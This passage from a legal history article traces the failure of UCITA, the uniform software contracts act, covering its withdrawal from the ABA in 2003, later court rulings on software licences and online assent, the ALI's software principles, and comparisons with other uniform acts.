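After the vote in Tucson, several commissioners circulated a petition to reclassify UCITA as a model act. In Lobert's view, the ULC would not have needed the ABA's approval with that change. The petitioners withdrew the proposal before a vote.

At the same meeting, K. King Burnett, the ULC's president, acknowledged that states were not widely enacting UCITA and that it would have difficulty winning support at the ABA. If neither situation improved within a year, he said, the ULC would have to consider a different approach. The commissioners also approved a new proposal on the scope of Article 2 that did not use UCITA's term "computer information". Lobert took this as a sign that the ULC might soon abandon UCITA's approach.

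On September 17, 2002, the ULC's Executive Committee removed UCITA from its list of acts for commissioners to promote actively, as Okerson later reported. Burnett still said publicly that the ULC would promote it in the 2003 legislative sessions. A legislator in Oklahoma or Nevada who relied on that statement would not have known that the act was no longer one of the ULC's priorities.

### Defeat at the bar association

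The ULC asked the ABA's House of Delegates to approve the amended act at its February 2003 meeting in Seattle. In the weeks before, the ABA's sections on business law, intellectual property, litigation, and tort and insurance practice each voted to reject the resolution or postpone it indefinitely. AFFECT lists these votes in a press release reproduced under Cognito's *ABA Withdraws Consideration of UCITA* (2003), a post on the technology site Slashdot.

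Two other warnings came from outside the usual dispute between suppliers and customers. The ABA's committee on law and national security told the ULC that UCITA might create a "significant security concern" for critical infrastructure. The amendments also failed to win over the ALI, whose withdrawal four years earlier had forced UCITA out of the Uniform Commercial Code. The ALI's president told the delegates he could not support approval.

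On February 10, the ULC withdrew its resolution and assured the delegates that it did not intend to bring the act back. The House never voted on UCITA, but the sections that knew most about the subject had declined to support it, including the business lawyers who would have had to use it. An ABA adviser had backed UCITA before Virginia's legislative committee in 1999, but that support proved a poor guide to the association's eventual position.

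### The end of promotion

The ULC held its next annual meeting in Washington in early August 2003. Burnett told the commissioners by letter that the Executive Committee had decided to dismiss the UCITA standby committee and spend no more resources promoting the act. Law Journal Newsletters' *Developments of Note* (2003) dates the decision to July 31 and attributes it to lack of acceptance and widespread political opposition. The ULC announced the decision in a press release the next day.

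UCITA was still officially a uniform act. The ULC had not reclassified it as a model act, and other supporters could still ask legislatures to pass it. Burnett wrote that it would remain a resource for lawyers, politicians and courts.

In the letter, Burnett praised the drafters and blamed politics. "Sometimes doing the right thing at the right time is not enough," Burnett wrote, adding that groundbreaking legislation is often ahead of its time or causes great political upheaval. Burnett said some consumer groups, insurance companies, libraries and their allies had mounted intense opposition "without the suggestion of concrete alternatives".

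That last charge is hard to reconcile with the 39 amendments that AFFECT had submitted in November 2001, many with full statutory wording. Burnett may have meant that the opponents never offered a complete act of their own. But the ABA's reviewers had recommended a redraft, and the ULC had kept its basic policies.

Nisbet replied that UCITA was "the wrong act as well as the wrong time". Braucher said that the debate was "not just 'politics'" and that the act had fundamental policy problems. In Braucher's view, the ULC could not write sound law for the information economy until it took users' criticisms seriously.

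Burnett was right that organized interests helped to defeat UCITA. Insurers lobbied for bomb-shelter laws and against bills to adopt UCITA because they expected the act to cost them money. But software companies had lobbied in favor of the act for similar reasons. Neither side's interests explain why eight of nine ABA reviewers found the text so difficult to use. The three ALI members who left the drafting in 1999 had warned that states might not adopt the act, before nearly all of this campaign took place.

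UCITA remained in force in Virginia and Maryland after the decision. Suppliers could still choose either state's law in their contracts, so the bomb-shelter states kept their protective laws. In 2004, Iowa put its bomb-shelter provision in a separate section, Iowa Legislature's *Computer information agreements* (2004), which is still in the state's 2026 code.

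## Software contracts without a uniform act, since 2003

UCITA's supporters had not wanted to wait for courts to settle whether ordinary software contracts were valid, but a federal appeals court had upheld the industry's standard licences in 1996, three years before the ULC approved UCITA. Later courts worked out usable tests for assent on websites, but they have agreed less about whether customers own the copies they pay for.

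### Terms that arrive after payment

ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It charged businesses a high price for the data and sold a consumer version on five discs for about $150. The consumer box mentioned a licence inside, which limited the product to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy in Wisconsin and formed a company that sold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

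In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, the trial judge refused to enforce the licence, reasoning that a buyer cannot agree to hidden terms. The judge also took the draft of Article 2B, which would expressly validate such licences, as an admission that existing law did not validate them. Easterbrook (1996) reversed that decision for the appeals court and wrote that drafters may propose clearer words without meaning to change the law.

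Easterbrook reasoned that Article 2 lets a seller decide what counts as acceptance. ProCD had invited buyers to accept by using the program after a chance to read the licence, and Zeidenberg did so instead of returning it for a refund. People also pay for insurance and airline tickets before seeing the detailed terms. Such licences are therefore binding unless a term is objectionable under ordinary contract law, for example because it is unconscionable. Copyright law did not override the licence either, because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the parties to it.

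This gave publishers most of what they would later get from UCITA's rules on assent, without the duty to pay a customer's return costs. Not all courts agreed. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), another appeals court had treated terms printed on a software box as a proposal to change a contract the parties had already made by telephone. Easterbrook distinguished that case as a conflict between two businesses' forms, whereas ProCD's sale involved only one form. In *Klocek v. Gateway* (2000), a federal trial court in Kansas rejected that distinction and held that a computer buyer was not bound by terms in the box.

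Washington's Supreme Court sided with publishers the same year, in *Mortenson v. Timberline*. A construction company had used a Timberline program with a bug to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but the court enforced a licence term that limited damages to the price of the program.

Most courts have since followed ProCD when the customer had to accept the licence before using the program and could return it for a refund. In those states, the consumer with the $100 program would be bound after clicking "I agree", just as under UCITA.

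### Notice and assent on websites

Netscape offered a free program on a web page that mentioned the licence only below the "Download" button, where users had to scroll down to see it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that users who clicked the button had not agreed to the licence, because a reasonable user would not have noticed the terms and clicking "Download" did not clearly signal agreement to them. Netscape therefore could not use the licence's arbitration clause to keep the users' claims out of court.

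Courts now broadly agree that terms are usually enforceable if the customer had to click "I agree", and usually unenforceable if they appear only behind an obscure link, unless the customer actually knew about them. Most disputes concern pages between these extremes, where a line of text near a sign-up button says that anyone who signs up accepts the terms.

In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), an appeals court enforced terms presented this way because the phone screen was uncluttered and the notice was close to the button. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), another appeals court rejected a notice in tiny grey type whose links did not look like links. The same court ruled for the customer again in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), over a dissent, because the sign-up screens did not make clear enough that the customer was agreeing to anything. A survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) includes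 a similar case about text messages from Subway, in which the trial court refused to order arbitration and the appeals court affirmed in 2020.

These courts apply much the same test but can reach different results on similar screens. Goldman, in *If You Want an Enforceable Online Contract*, quotes a judge's remark, in a case involving the ticket seller Eventbrite, that cases have turned on "seemingly small differences in design". Eventbrite could not prove what its screens had looked like when the plaintiffs signed up.

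UCITA would probably not have prevented this uncertainty. Its test also depended on whether a reasonable person would have noticed the terms, so a judge would still have had to look at each screen.

### Sale or licence, goods or service

ProCD's case left open whether a software customer owns the copy. In *Softman v. Adobe* (2001), a distributor bought boxed collections of Adobe programs and resold them separately, which Adobe's licence did not allow. The federal trial court held that Adobe had sold the copies, regardless of what Adobe called the deal, because customers paid once and could keep them indefinitely. The distributor had also never accepted the licence, because it had never installed the programs. EFF's *Contracts* cites the case as a rejection of the idea behind UCITA that software transactions are licences, not sales of goods.

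Appeals courts have emphasised different facts in deciding whether a customer owns a copy of a program or only licenses it. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the court held that a business owned its copies of custom programs, even without formal title, because it had paid a lot for them and could use them forever. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), another court held that a man had no right to sell used design software on eBay. It treated a customer as a licensee if the publisher called the deal a licence, significantly restricted transfers and imposed notable restrictions on use. A publisher can meet all three conditions by writing a suitable form, the result Braucher had feared from UCITA. But UCITA could not have settled the question, because federal copyright law governs it.

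Courts have also continued to stretch Article 2 to cover software. LexBlog describes a lawsuit in which AVG, the supplier of a computer maintenance program, argued that Article 2 did not apply because it had sold a service. The court disagreed and let the customer's express warranty claim proceed. Rustad (2019) argues in *A Commercial Law for Software Contracting* that courts have extended Article 2 too far and that the UCC's sponsors should write a new Article 2B for software licences and an Article 2C for software that customers use online. Twenty years after the vote in Denver, at least some specialists therefore still saw the gap that UCITA was meant to fill.

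### The two enacted statutes

Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* was still in the state's code on August 6, 2026. Legislators last amended its definitions in 2004. The code's list of sections shows they also repealed section 104, the opt-in rule that librarians had tried to narrow in 2000, and added a section titled "Consumer protection law governs". Maryland's act was in the state's code in 2023, according to Maryland Statutes' *Pretransaction Disclosures in Internet-Type Transactions* (2023).

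No one seems to have systematically counted the decisions that apply either statute. In 2010, Goldman's *Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Largely Gutted* reported that a quick search of a legal database found 16 case citations to UCITA, none since 2008. Some of those cases did not interpret the act. Settlements and jury verdicts often leave no published opinion, so the act may have affected more disputes than the search found.

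Goldman searched because of *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010), in which a federal court in Virginia had applied the act. Cvent accused Eventbrite of breaching the terms of Cvent's website by copying its venue listings. The link to those terms was one of 28 in small type at the bottom of the page, and it led only to an index of agreements. The judge found no contract under ordinary law. Cvent's UCITA argument also failed, as Williams Mullen explains, because the site had not given users a reasonable opportunity to review the terms.

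Another case favored a customer more strongly. *Damages under the Virginia Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (Delaney and Temeles, 2009) describes it as the first case decided under Virginia's act. Blue Line, which ran a job website for police and security work, hired Redmon Group to build a better site for $598,441. The project ran late and over budget, and the drafts Blue Line saw had hundreds of errors. Blue Line ended the contract and sued.

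The contract excluded consequential damages, such as lost profits. But UCITA allowed a customer to recover the "market value" of what the supplier had failed to deliver, and classed this as direct damages. Blue Line's expert valued the missing website at $2 million, based partly on its expected income. Redmon replied that this amounted to lost profits, and cited an official comment defining value as generally the contract price. Delaney and Temeles argue that the comment contradicted the statute. In December 2008, the jury awarded $1.14 million, 90 percent more than the contract price.

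One verdict is weak evidence of how UCITA usually worked, but it shows that the act could hurt a supplier that had excluded consequential damages. It also bears out the ABA working group's prediction that people would need lawsuits to find out what the act meant. Virginia's courts have decided most other disputes without the act. Virginia CLE's *Electronic Contracts* (2019), a manual for the state's lawyers, explains that courts have largely used general contract law for electronic contracts, and calls UCITA a "failed attempt" at a uniform law. The manual's example of an enforceable click-wrap contract is a case in which students had to click "I Agree" before submitting papers to a plagiarism detection site.

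Critics had feared that suppliers everywhere would choose Maryland or Virginia law. In September 2000, Nextgov's *Licensing law may have national reach* reported that legal experts did not expect a rush to do so, but that December eWeek's *UCITA Is The Wrong Answer* warned of a "burgeoning practice" of choosing Maryland law. The experts were probably right. *"Unfair" Dispute Resolution Clauses* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2007) examined a collection of software licences and found that vendors most often chose their home state's law and courts, for convenience, and used such clauses less often than commentators had feared. The study's summary gives no separate figure for Maryland or Virginia.

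Some contracts even choose Maryland law while rejecting its version of UCITA. Law Insider's *MUCITA Sample Clauses* reproduces one such clause. For suppliers, a favorable but unfamiliar statute may not have been worth the risk that a court in the customer's state would refuse to apply it. Goldman wrote in 2007 that Maryland and Virginia looked "a little foolish" for adopting a complex law that no other state shared.

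### The ALI's principles for judges

After leaving the UCITA project, the ALI turned to drafting principles for software contracts. O'Rourke (2007), in *Software Contracting*, introduced a draft by arguing that UCITA's near demise, and a revision of Article 2 that states were unlikely to enact, had left a "legal vacuum". Restating the case law would have been premature because judges and technology were still changing it, so the drafters would recommend good rules and leave courts free to use them or not. According to Hillman and O'Rourke (2009), in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, the ALI's members approved the text unanimously on May 19, 2009, 11 years after they sent Article 2B back to its drafters.

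The drafters, Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, chose a narrower subject than UCITA's. Their article for computing professionals, *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, calls it a "trap" to cover all kinds of digital information. They left out digital media and databases and wrote rules that could apply whether a court called the deal a sale or a licence.

Under a recommended procedure, a publisher could make a standard form for widely available software binding by putting the terms online before the sale, letting customers read them before paying, obtaining agreement beside or at the end of the terms, and letting customers keep a copy. Braucher had wanted this kind of early disclosure from UCITA, but it may not have helped much. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed the online activity of 47,399 households at 81 software retailers and found that more prominent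 disclosure made people only about 0.36 percent more likely to look at the licence. Ordinary customers will not read the terms, but disclosure can still help if journalists or a few careful shoppers do.

The most disputed rule was a warranty that paid-for software had no material hidden defects that the supplier knew about. A defect was material if it amounted to a material breach of the contract, and hidden if the customer's testing, or the testing a customer should have done, would not reveal it. Suppliers could not disclaim the warranty, but could avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand it. UCITA's drafting committee had rejected a similar proposal. In *A first look at the proposed Principles*, Kaner welcomed the rule as traditional in commercial law. Under it, Mortenson could have argued that Timberline should pay for the bug it knew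 about but had not disclosed.

CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries* reports that vendors and trade groups feared crushing liability, higher prices and less innovation because all software has bugs. The rule is narrower than that objection implies, since it does not cover bugs the supplier did not know about or had disclosed. The lawyer Mark Radcliffe raised a better objection, telling CBS News that nobody could be sure what "material" and "hidden" would mean. A publisher with thousands of open bug reports would have to guess which a court might later consider serious. Hillman and O'Rourke replied that courts already had long experience with material breach, and that the rule mostly restated existing duties not to conceal defects.

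The principles also limited a supplier's power to disable software remotely after a breach. By 2002, as Hillman and O'Rourke note, UCITA prohibited this altogether. The principles prohibited it in consumer deals and in standard-form deals for widely available software. In other deals, they allowed it only if the contract conspicuously provided for it and the supplier gave the customer notice and a chance to fix the breach, then obtained a court order. The trucking company whose supplier wanted to shut down its dispatch system could have made the supplier go to court first. But like UCITA, the principles gave less protection to customers who used a program on the supplier's computers, because refusing them access did not count as disabling the software.

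None of these rules binds anyone until a court adopts it. If a customer in Ohio sues over a known defect, the customer's lawyer must persuade the judge to adopt the warranty, whereas a statute would require the judge to apply it. Other Ohio courts need not follow that decision unless a higher court agrees, and a customer in Indiana would have to persuade a court there separately. A court also cannot use the principles to override a statute, and Article 2 lets sellers disclaim implied warranties. The judge would therefore have to treat the duty to disclose as part of good faith or the law of fraud.

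Principles written for courts have advantages over a uniform act when a subject divides powerful groups. Industries cannot block them in a legislative committee or bargain for exclusions state by state, and a judge can adopt one rule without adopting the rest. The ALI has since chosen the same form for its project on civil liability for AI. But acceptance by courts is harder to measure than enactment. No count of decisions adopting the software principles seems to exist, but Rustad's account of courts still relying on Article 2 a decade later suggests that they had modest influence.

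### Gains and losses

Leaving software contracts to the courts gave publishers much of the certainty they had wanted from UCITA, and spared most states a long statute written for discs and early websites. Judges could adapt the rules on notice to phone screens without waiting for 50 legislatures to amend a statute. They did this mainly with general contract law. After finishing the principles, Hillman (2010) asked in *Contract Law in Context* whether specialized contract law is wise at all, and the courts' reliance on general law gives that question some weight.

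Customers went without some protections in UCITA, including payment of return costs and the mass-market rules for small businesses. Courts also did little about the content of licences. According to Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor on Changes in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, 39 percent of 264 consumer software licences changed at least one term materially between 2003 and 2010, and the average licence became longer and more favorable to the seller. UCITA might not have prevented this, because most of its rules were defaults that a standard form contract could replace.

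Case law also develops only when disputes reach court. In *Specht*, *Meyer*, *Berman* and *Chabolla*, the companies were trying to enforce arbitration clauses. When a company wins such a case, a private arbitrator usually decides the rest of the dispute, and the arbitrator's decision does not bind later courts. Enforcing online contracts has therefore probably left courts with fewer chances to decide what those contracts may contain.

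## Explanations for the failure, tested against other uniform acts

Courts upheld most software licences without UCITA, so the states could evidently manage without it. That does not explain why four legislatures passed laws to keep it out, or why nearly every state enacted UETA, which the ULC had approved at the same meeting. Participants and scholars have offered at least seven explanations for UCITA's failure:

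- Braucher blamed its content, which favored software vendors over their customers.
- The three ALI members who left the project blamed a drafting process that put quick approval ahead of answering objections. The ALI's withdrawal then kept the act out of the UCC.
- The ABA's reviewers found the text too difficult even for knowledgeable lawyers.
- The American Hotel & Motel Association, among others, thought the act too broad for states to enact uniformly.
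- Razook argues in *The Politics and Promise of Ucita* that the act alienated powerful business customers, a group whose support had helped the UCC succeed.
- Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999), in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, argued that a uniform act mattered little as long as contracts could choose their own law.
- The ULC's president, K. King Burnett, blamed politics and bad timing.

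### The record of other acts

Other uniform acts provide a rough test of these explanations. For example, if lack of ALI support causes an act to fail, other acts without that support should fail too. The table compares UCITA with seven acts or sets of amendments. The count for the Trade Secrets Act comes from the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025), and the count for the Transfers to Minors Act comes from Stradley's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*.

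| Act | Subject | ULC approval | ALI support | Enactments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Theft of confidential business information | 1979, amended 1985 | No | 52 jurisdictions by July 2025 |
| Transfers to Minors Act | Property that adults hold for children | 1983 | No | All 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands |
| Revised UCC Article 9 | Loans secured by property other than land | 1998 | Yes | All 50 states by January 2002 |
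| UETA | Electronic records and signatures | 1999 | No | 49 states |
| UCITA | Software and online information contracts | 1999 | Withdrawn | Two states |
| Amendments to UCC Article 2 | Sales of goods | 2002 | Yes, from 2003 | None, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011 |
| Personal Data Protection Act | How businesses handle personal data | 2021 | No | None by the end of 2024 |
| 2022 UCC amendments | Digital assets, such as cryptocurrency | 2022 | Yes | About half the states by the end of 2024 |

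Most bills to enact uniform acts fail in any given year, even when the acts are uncontroversial. The Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Report 2021 / 2022* (2022) counts 141 introductions of its acts in state legislatures in the 2022 legislative year, when four legislatures did not meet, and 42 enactments, or about 30 percent. UCITA passed in two of the more than 20 states that considered it. The gap is large, although the comparison is unfair to UCITA in one respect, because the 2022 figure includes acts that the ULC had been promoting for years.

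An explanation looks weaker if other acts succeeded despite the same problem, or failed without it. The next table applies both tests. Some labels, such as whether a text is difficult or favors one side, are matters of judgement.

| Suspected cause | Succeeded despite it | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| The text favored one side | Revised Article 9, which favored lenders | No clear case |
| The ALI did not support it | UETA, Trade Secrets Act, Transfers to Minors Act | Amendments to Article 2 |
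| The text was long and difficult | Revised Article 9 | Personal Data Protection Act |
| It covered many industries | UETA, revised Article 9 | Marital Property Act of 1983, which only Wisconsin enacted |
| Organized businesses expected to lose from it | No clear case | Marital Property Act |
| Contracts could already choose the law | The original Article 2 | Personal Data Protection Act |
| The technology was new | UETA, 2022 UCC amendments | Amendments to Article 2 |

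### The missing co-sponsor

Kobayashi and Ribstein doubted in 1999 that UCITA would be very successful, partly because it had lost its place in the UCC. They noted that, on average, states had not widely adopted the acts that the ULC sponsored alone.

Some uniform acts have done far better than that average. The ULC sponsored UETA, the Trade Secrets Act and the Transfers to Minors Act without the ALI, and each is now law almost everywhere. The amendments to Article 2 had both sponsors and the UCC's name, but no state enacted them. ALI sponsorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to succeed.

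The ALI's withdrawal probably hurt the act mainly by drawing attention to faults that the ABA's reviewers also found three years later. If the ALI had stayed but the text had not changed, insurers and other business customers would still have had most of their reasons to oppose the act.

The ULC's procedures do not explain UCITA's failure either, because the ULC wrote UETA under the same rules and with some of the same people. UETA's official text, published under the ULC's old name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, lists Stephen Chow as a member of the drafting committee and Amelia Boss as an ABA adviser. Chow had dissented from the draft of Article 2B, and Boss was one of the three ALI members who refused to advise on UCITA. Only UETA produced a consensus, so something about UCITA's subject or its committee's decisions must account for the difference.

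### Difficult laws and broad laws

Revised Article 9 is at least as hard to read as UCITA. It lets a lender take a claim on a borrower's equipment, inventory or unpaid customer invoices and protect that claim by filing a public notice that other lenders can find before they lend. For many kinds of property, the revision moved filing from the state where the property was to the state where the borrower was located.

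If Ohio had adopted revised Article 9 and Indiana had kept the old version, a bank lending to an Ohio company with machines in Indiana might have had to file and search in both states. Lenders therefore had a strong reason to want every legislature to act. The sponsors set a common starting date of July 1, 2001, and nearly all the states met it. The lawyers who would have to learn the new text used Article 9 every day, and their clients wanted the revision.

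The revision did have losers. Schwartz, in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, notes another scholar's criticism that the drafters had not considered tort claimants' interests. If a company goes bankrupt, its lenders may have first claim on nearly everything it owns, ahead of people injured by its products. But people do not know in advance that they will be injured, so they have no trade association to lobby for them. The drafters also left the courts to decide one of the most disputed consumer questions, whether a lender that broke the rules when repossessing a consumer's property could still collect the rest of the debt.

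A uniform act that is hard to understand can still pass if the people who must use it want its rules. UCITA's difficulty did more harm because many of its intended users were customers who disliked the rules they could understand.

Breadth alone does not explain UCITA's failure either. UETA covers a wider range of transactions, including business, commercial and governmental dealings of almost every kind. But it has only 21 sections, and its introduction describes it as "minimalist and procedural" and not a general contracting statute. For example, state law outside UETA still determines whether a mistake undoes a contract. UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically.

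To illustrate the problem UETA was meant to solve, the introduction cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled checks. UETA let an electronic copy satisfy such laws without changing who owed money to whom, and few people had a reason to defend the paper requirement.

UCITA covered many subjects, and its rules shifted money and risk, so each added subject created new opponents. Later excluding some industries removed part of the opposition, which suggests that a narrower act would have had fewer opponents. It would still have faced opposition from companies that bought software.

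### Customers who were also sellers

In *The Politics and Promise of Ucita*, Razook argues that businesses are comfortable with Article 2's freedom of contract because they both buy and sell goods. A wholesaler may dislike a clause limiting the manufacturer's liability when it buys goods, but it needs a similar clause when it sells them and usually puts one in its own contracts with shops. Most companies that license software from vendors, however, never license any to others, so they are bound by the vendors' terms without getting a chance to use similar terms themselves.

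Business customers were slightly less one-sided than this suggests. Kobayashi and Ribstein write that when a representative of the Society for Information Management asked for a rule on product quality at a November 1998 drafting meeting, Nimmer, the reporter, asked whether the society's members would accept the same rule when they sold their own products.

The fight over Article 2 a few years later suggests an answer. The proposed amendments were friendlier to consumers than UCITA, and many businesses opposed them for that reason. Towle, a lawyer who had spoken for trade groups during the drafting, wrote in *Revised UCC Articles Erect New Hurdles for E-Commerce* (2003) that nobody governed by the UCC had supported the revisions. The opponents Towle lists include the National Association of Manufacturers, the US Chamber of Commerce, car makers, electronics firms, lawyers for General Electric,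 and AFFECT, the coalition that led the campaign against UCITA.

Two of Towle's objections show what sellers feared. Under the amendments, a seller could be liable to a customer it had no contract with if the product did not match a factual claim in an advertisement. A seller also could not recover consequential damages from a consumer. For example, if a consumer bought a phone containing a database of telephone numbers and posted the database online, the seller could not recover the lost value of the data. Towle thought this rule would encourage consumers to break their contracts.

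Opponents thought UCITA and the Article 2 amendments favored opposite sides, and both failed. Insurers, manufacturers and retailers stood to lose from each. This is the best evidence that organized business opposition mattered more than whether an act favored buyers or sellers. Revised Article 9 also fits this explanation, since it had an obvious beneficiary but no comparable group of businesses opposed it.

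A dispute over choice of law supports the same conclusion. Under UCITA, the vendor's location would have determined which mandatory consumer rules applied to a download. A revision of UCC Article 1, the code's general provisions, based this on the consumer's home instead. According to Towle, the applicable law could then change if the consumer moved during the contract, and a seller might have to track millions of customers. States that enacted the revised Article 1 left this rule out, and in 2008 the sponsors replaced it with one close to the old law. They could do so because the rule was one section of an otherwise acceptable text, whereas UCITA's opponents objected to its central sections, on assent, warranties, resale and remote disabling.

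The three ALI members predicted this kind of opposition in May 1999. Their warning deserves more weight than explanations from 2003, when the act had already failed and each side could choose a reason that suited it.

Organized opposition is still an incomplete explanation, because it does not account for why the drafters let so many powerful groups become opponents, or why Virginia's legislature passed the act almost unanimously. Opponents in Virginia had little time, and the legislature offered them a second study. Opponents in other states had more time and knew better what to object to.

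### A model of private legislatures

Four years before the vote in Denver, the law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott had proposed a theory of how such drafting goes wrong. *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995) treated the ULC and the ALI as private legislatures, bodies that debate and vote on laws but cannot enact them. Schwartz and Scott modeled what kind of text would win approval, given what the participants want and the organization's procedures.

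It makes three main predictions. Private legislatures will usually reject major reforms. When one interest group dominates, they will tend to write precise rules that serve that group, because precise rules leave courts little room for other interpretations. When strong groups compete, the legislatures will either write vague standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, or fail to agree.

When Kobayashi and Ribstein applied the model to UCITA, it seemed to predict a vague text or none, because several strong groups were competing and the commissioners probably knew little about software. The ULC instead approved more than 100 sections, many of them highly specific. Kobayashi and Ribstein suggested that the ALI's withdrawal explained the difference, because the ALI's academic reformers would probably have forced the vague compromises that the model predicts.

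Alternatively, software companies may have come to dominate the drafting as other groups left or won exclusions. The model would then predict the precise rules. But if the model can explain either vague or precise rules, depending on how one counts the interest groups, UCITA's text is a weak test of the model.

The model fits Article 2 better. Mooney's *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"* reports Scott's argument that consumer advocates, sellers of goods and information businesses had blocked one another and so preserved the old law. The sponsors eventually approved amendments, but the stalemate then continued in the legislatures. Schwartz argued that no critic had offered a theory that predicted the form of the Article 2 and Article 9 revisions as accurately.

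Mooney was skeptical, and cited the scholars Peter Alces and David Frisch, who had challenged the assumptions behind Scott's work. Drafting committees include people chosen for balance and geography as well as expertise. The wider membership reads position papers and debates the drafts, so it does not simply follow the committee. Committee members may also favor a revision because they think it will improve the law, without representing anyone who would profit from it.

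Schwartz and Scott described their evidence as mostly anecdote and impression, and it came only from business law. Their most useful conclusion for UCITA does not depend on their formal model. They thought the ULC worked well on technical subjects where people agreed about the underlying values and the act would not create large winners and losers. UETA and the Transfers to Minors Act fit that description, but UCITA did not, because it decided who would bear the cost of faulty software.

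### Whether the states needed the same law

Other studies examine whether uniformity was worth having. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) weighed the costs and benefits of uniformity for different kinds of ULC proposals and compared the results with which proposals states had adopted. They found that states tended to adopt the acts for which uniformity was efficient, but that the ULC also proposed many other acts and its influence led states to adopt some of them.

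By this reasoning, UCITA should have done well. Sales law is a standard example of a subject where uniformity helps, because people who make quick, routine purchases do not want to research another state's law. In their 1999 article, Kobayashi and Ribstein acknowledged that their data "appear to predict that the states will adopt UCITA", but they doubted this would happen. Their doubts proved right, although one act's failure can't refute a finding about a general tendency.

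They also thought UCITA dealt with two different kinds of contract. The case for uniformity was strong in the mass market, where nobody can afford to negotiate each sale, but weaker for custom programs, where the parties bargain anyway. The ULC asked states to adopt one text for both. Software was also changing quickly, while the ULC revised its acts only occasionally and then had to persuade every legislature again.

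In a later paper, Kobayashi and Ribstein used a simple model to show how a single text can fit its users badly. Businesses are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 by the rule each prefers. A statute at point *s* costs a business at point *x* τ(*s* − *x*)², where τ sets the scale, so the cost rises steeply with distance. The average cost is τ/12 if the statute is at the midpoint and 7τ/48, or 75 percent higher, if it is at one quarter.

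They argued that the ULC has no strong reason to choose the midpoint because it cares more about states adopting its text than about the text suiting the businesses that use it. That seems too harsh, since an act that suits few people will be hard to enact. UCITA illustrates both points, since its text was far from what many customers wanted and most states did not enact it. The model also leaves out consumers, who were a large part of the dispute.

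Kobayashi and Ribstein preferred to let the parties choose their law. If enough parties chose one state's statute, their contracts would create a common body of cases and forms without all 50 states having to enact it. Kobayashi and Ribstein welcomed the end of Article 2B because it made individual states more likely to pass laws to attract technology firms. Virginia and Connecticut had already considered bills based on drafts of Article 2B, though neither bill had become law.

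Little of this happened. No third state enacted UCITA, and Marotta-Wurgler found that vendors most often chose the law of their home state. Choice of law hurt UCITA because it gave people a reason to fight another state's statute. Customers would not have needed bomb-shelter laws if they had thought that choice-of-law clauses made the act unimportant.

By contrast, Hahn and Layne-Farrar (2002) concluded in *An Economic Assessment of UCITA* that adopting the act would almost surely leave people better off. They expected it to reduce the cost of learning different state laws, negotiating contracts and going to court, and saw few costs, though they conceded that there was no practical way to measure the benefits or the costs.

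*An Economic Assessment of UCITA* gave no figures, so its confidence is hard to justify. Most of the benefits it listed depended on states having the same law, but it also counted a state's freedom to modify the text as a reason not to worry about the act's costs. Each modification would reduce those benefits, as the differences between Virginia's and Maryland's versions soon showed. The paper also argued that states had written no laws for retail software in two decades. Louisiana had passed a software licence law in the 1980s, but federal courts held that copyright law preempted it.

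Even if Hahn and Layne-Farrar were right about the total benefit, it would have consisted of small savings on millions of contracts. An insurer that feared a remote shutdown of its claims system had a much stronger reason to hire a lobbyist than a customer who might save a few dollars.

States can also converge without the ULC. *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1996) found significant uniformity, where it was worth having, in state laws on limited liability companies, which are businesses whose owners are not personally liable for their debts. No central body had guided the states. *Larry Ribstein's Federalism Scholarship and the Unfinished Agenda* (Carney, 2014) reports that states adopted these laws' provisions on outsiders and taxes at an average rate of 62 percent. Carney's own study found that an average of 87 percent of states had adopted the mandatory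 provisions of a model corporation act.

Data privacy is a more recent example. When the ULC approved the Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021, California, Virginia and Colorado already had their own laws, and many later states copied much of Virginia's. By the end of 2024, about 19 states had broad privacy laws, but none had enacted the ULC's text. States clearly wanted privacy laws and were willing to borrow them, but they had found another text to borrow before the ULC finished its own.

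No state wrote a rival to UCITA that other states copied, which suggests that demand for a new software statute was weak once courts had begun to enforce ordinary licences. "Little need" is therefore a reasonable explanation for why many legislatures did nothing, but it cannot explain why others passed laws against UCITA.

### UETA and the federal reward

UETA had an advantage that the other acts in the table lacked. On June 30, 2000, less than a year after the ULC approved UETA, President Clinton signed E-SIGN, the federal electronic signatures law. Section 101 of E-SIGN provides that a signature or contract in interstate commerce is not invalid just because it is electronic. Section 102 lets a state replace that rule with its own law only if that law meets one of two tests.

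1. The state can enact UETA as the ULC approved it in 1999. This is the easier test, because the state does not have to show that its rules are consistent with E-SIGN. There is one exception. UETA invites each state to list further laws that it does not want the act to cover, and E-SIGN overrides any exclusion on that list that is inconsistent with the federal law.
2. The state can write different rules. They must be consistent with E-SIGN and must not favor a particular technology. If the state passes them after June 30, 2000, they must also refer to E-SIGN expressly.

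A state that enacts UETA unchanged qualifies under the first test, and its own law governs. Suppose a legislator wants to amend the bill so that only signatures made with a certain kind of encryption are valid. The amended bill would fail the first test because it changes the text and the second because it favors a technology, so federal law would displace the state's rule. Supporters of the bill can therefore tell the legislator that the state may lose control of the subject if it changes the text.

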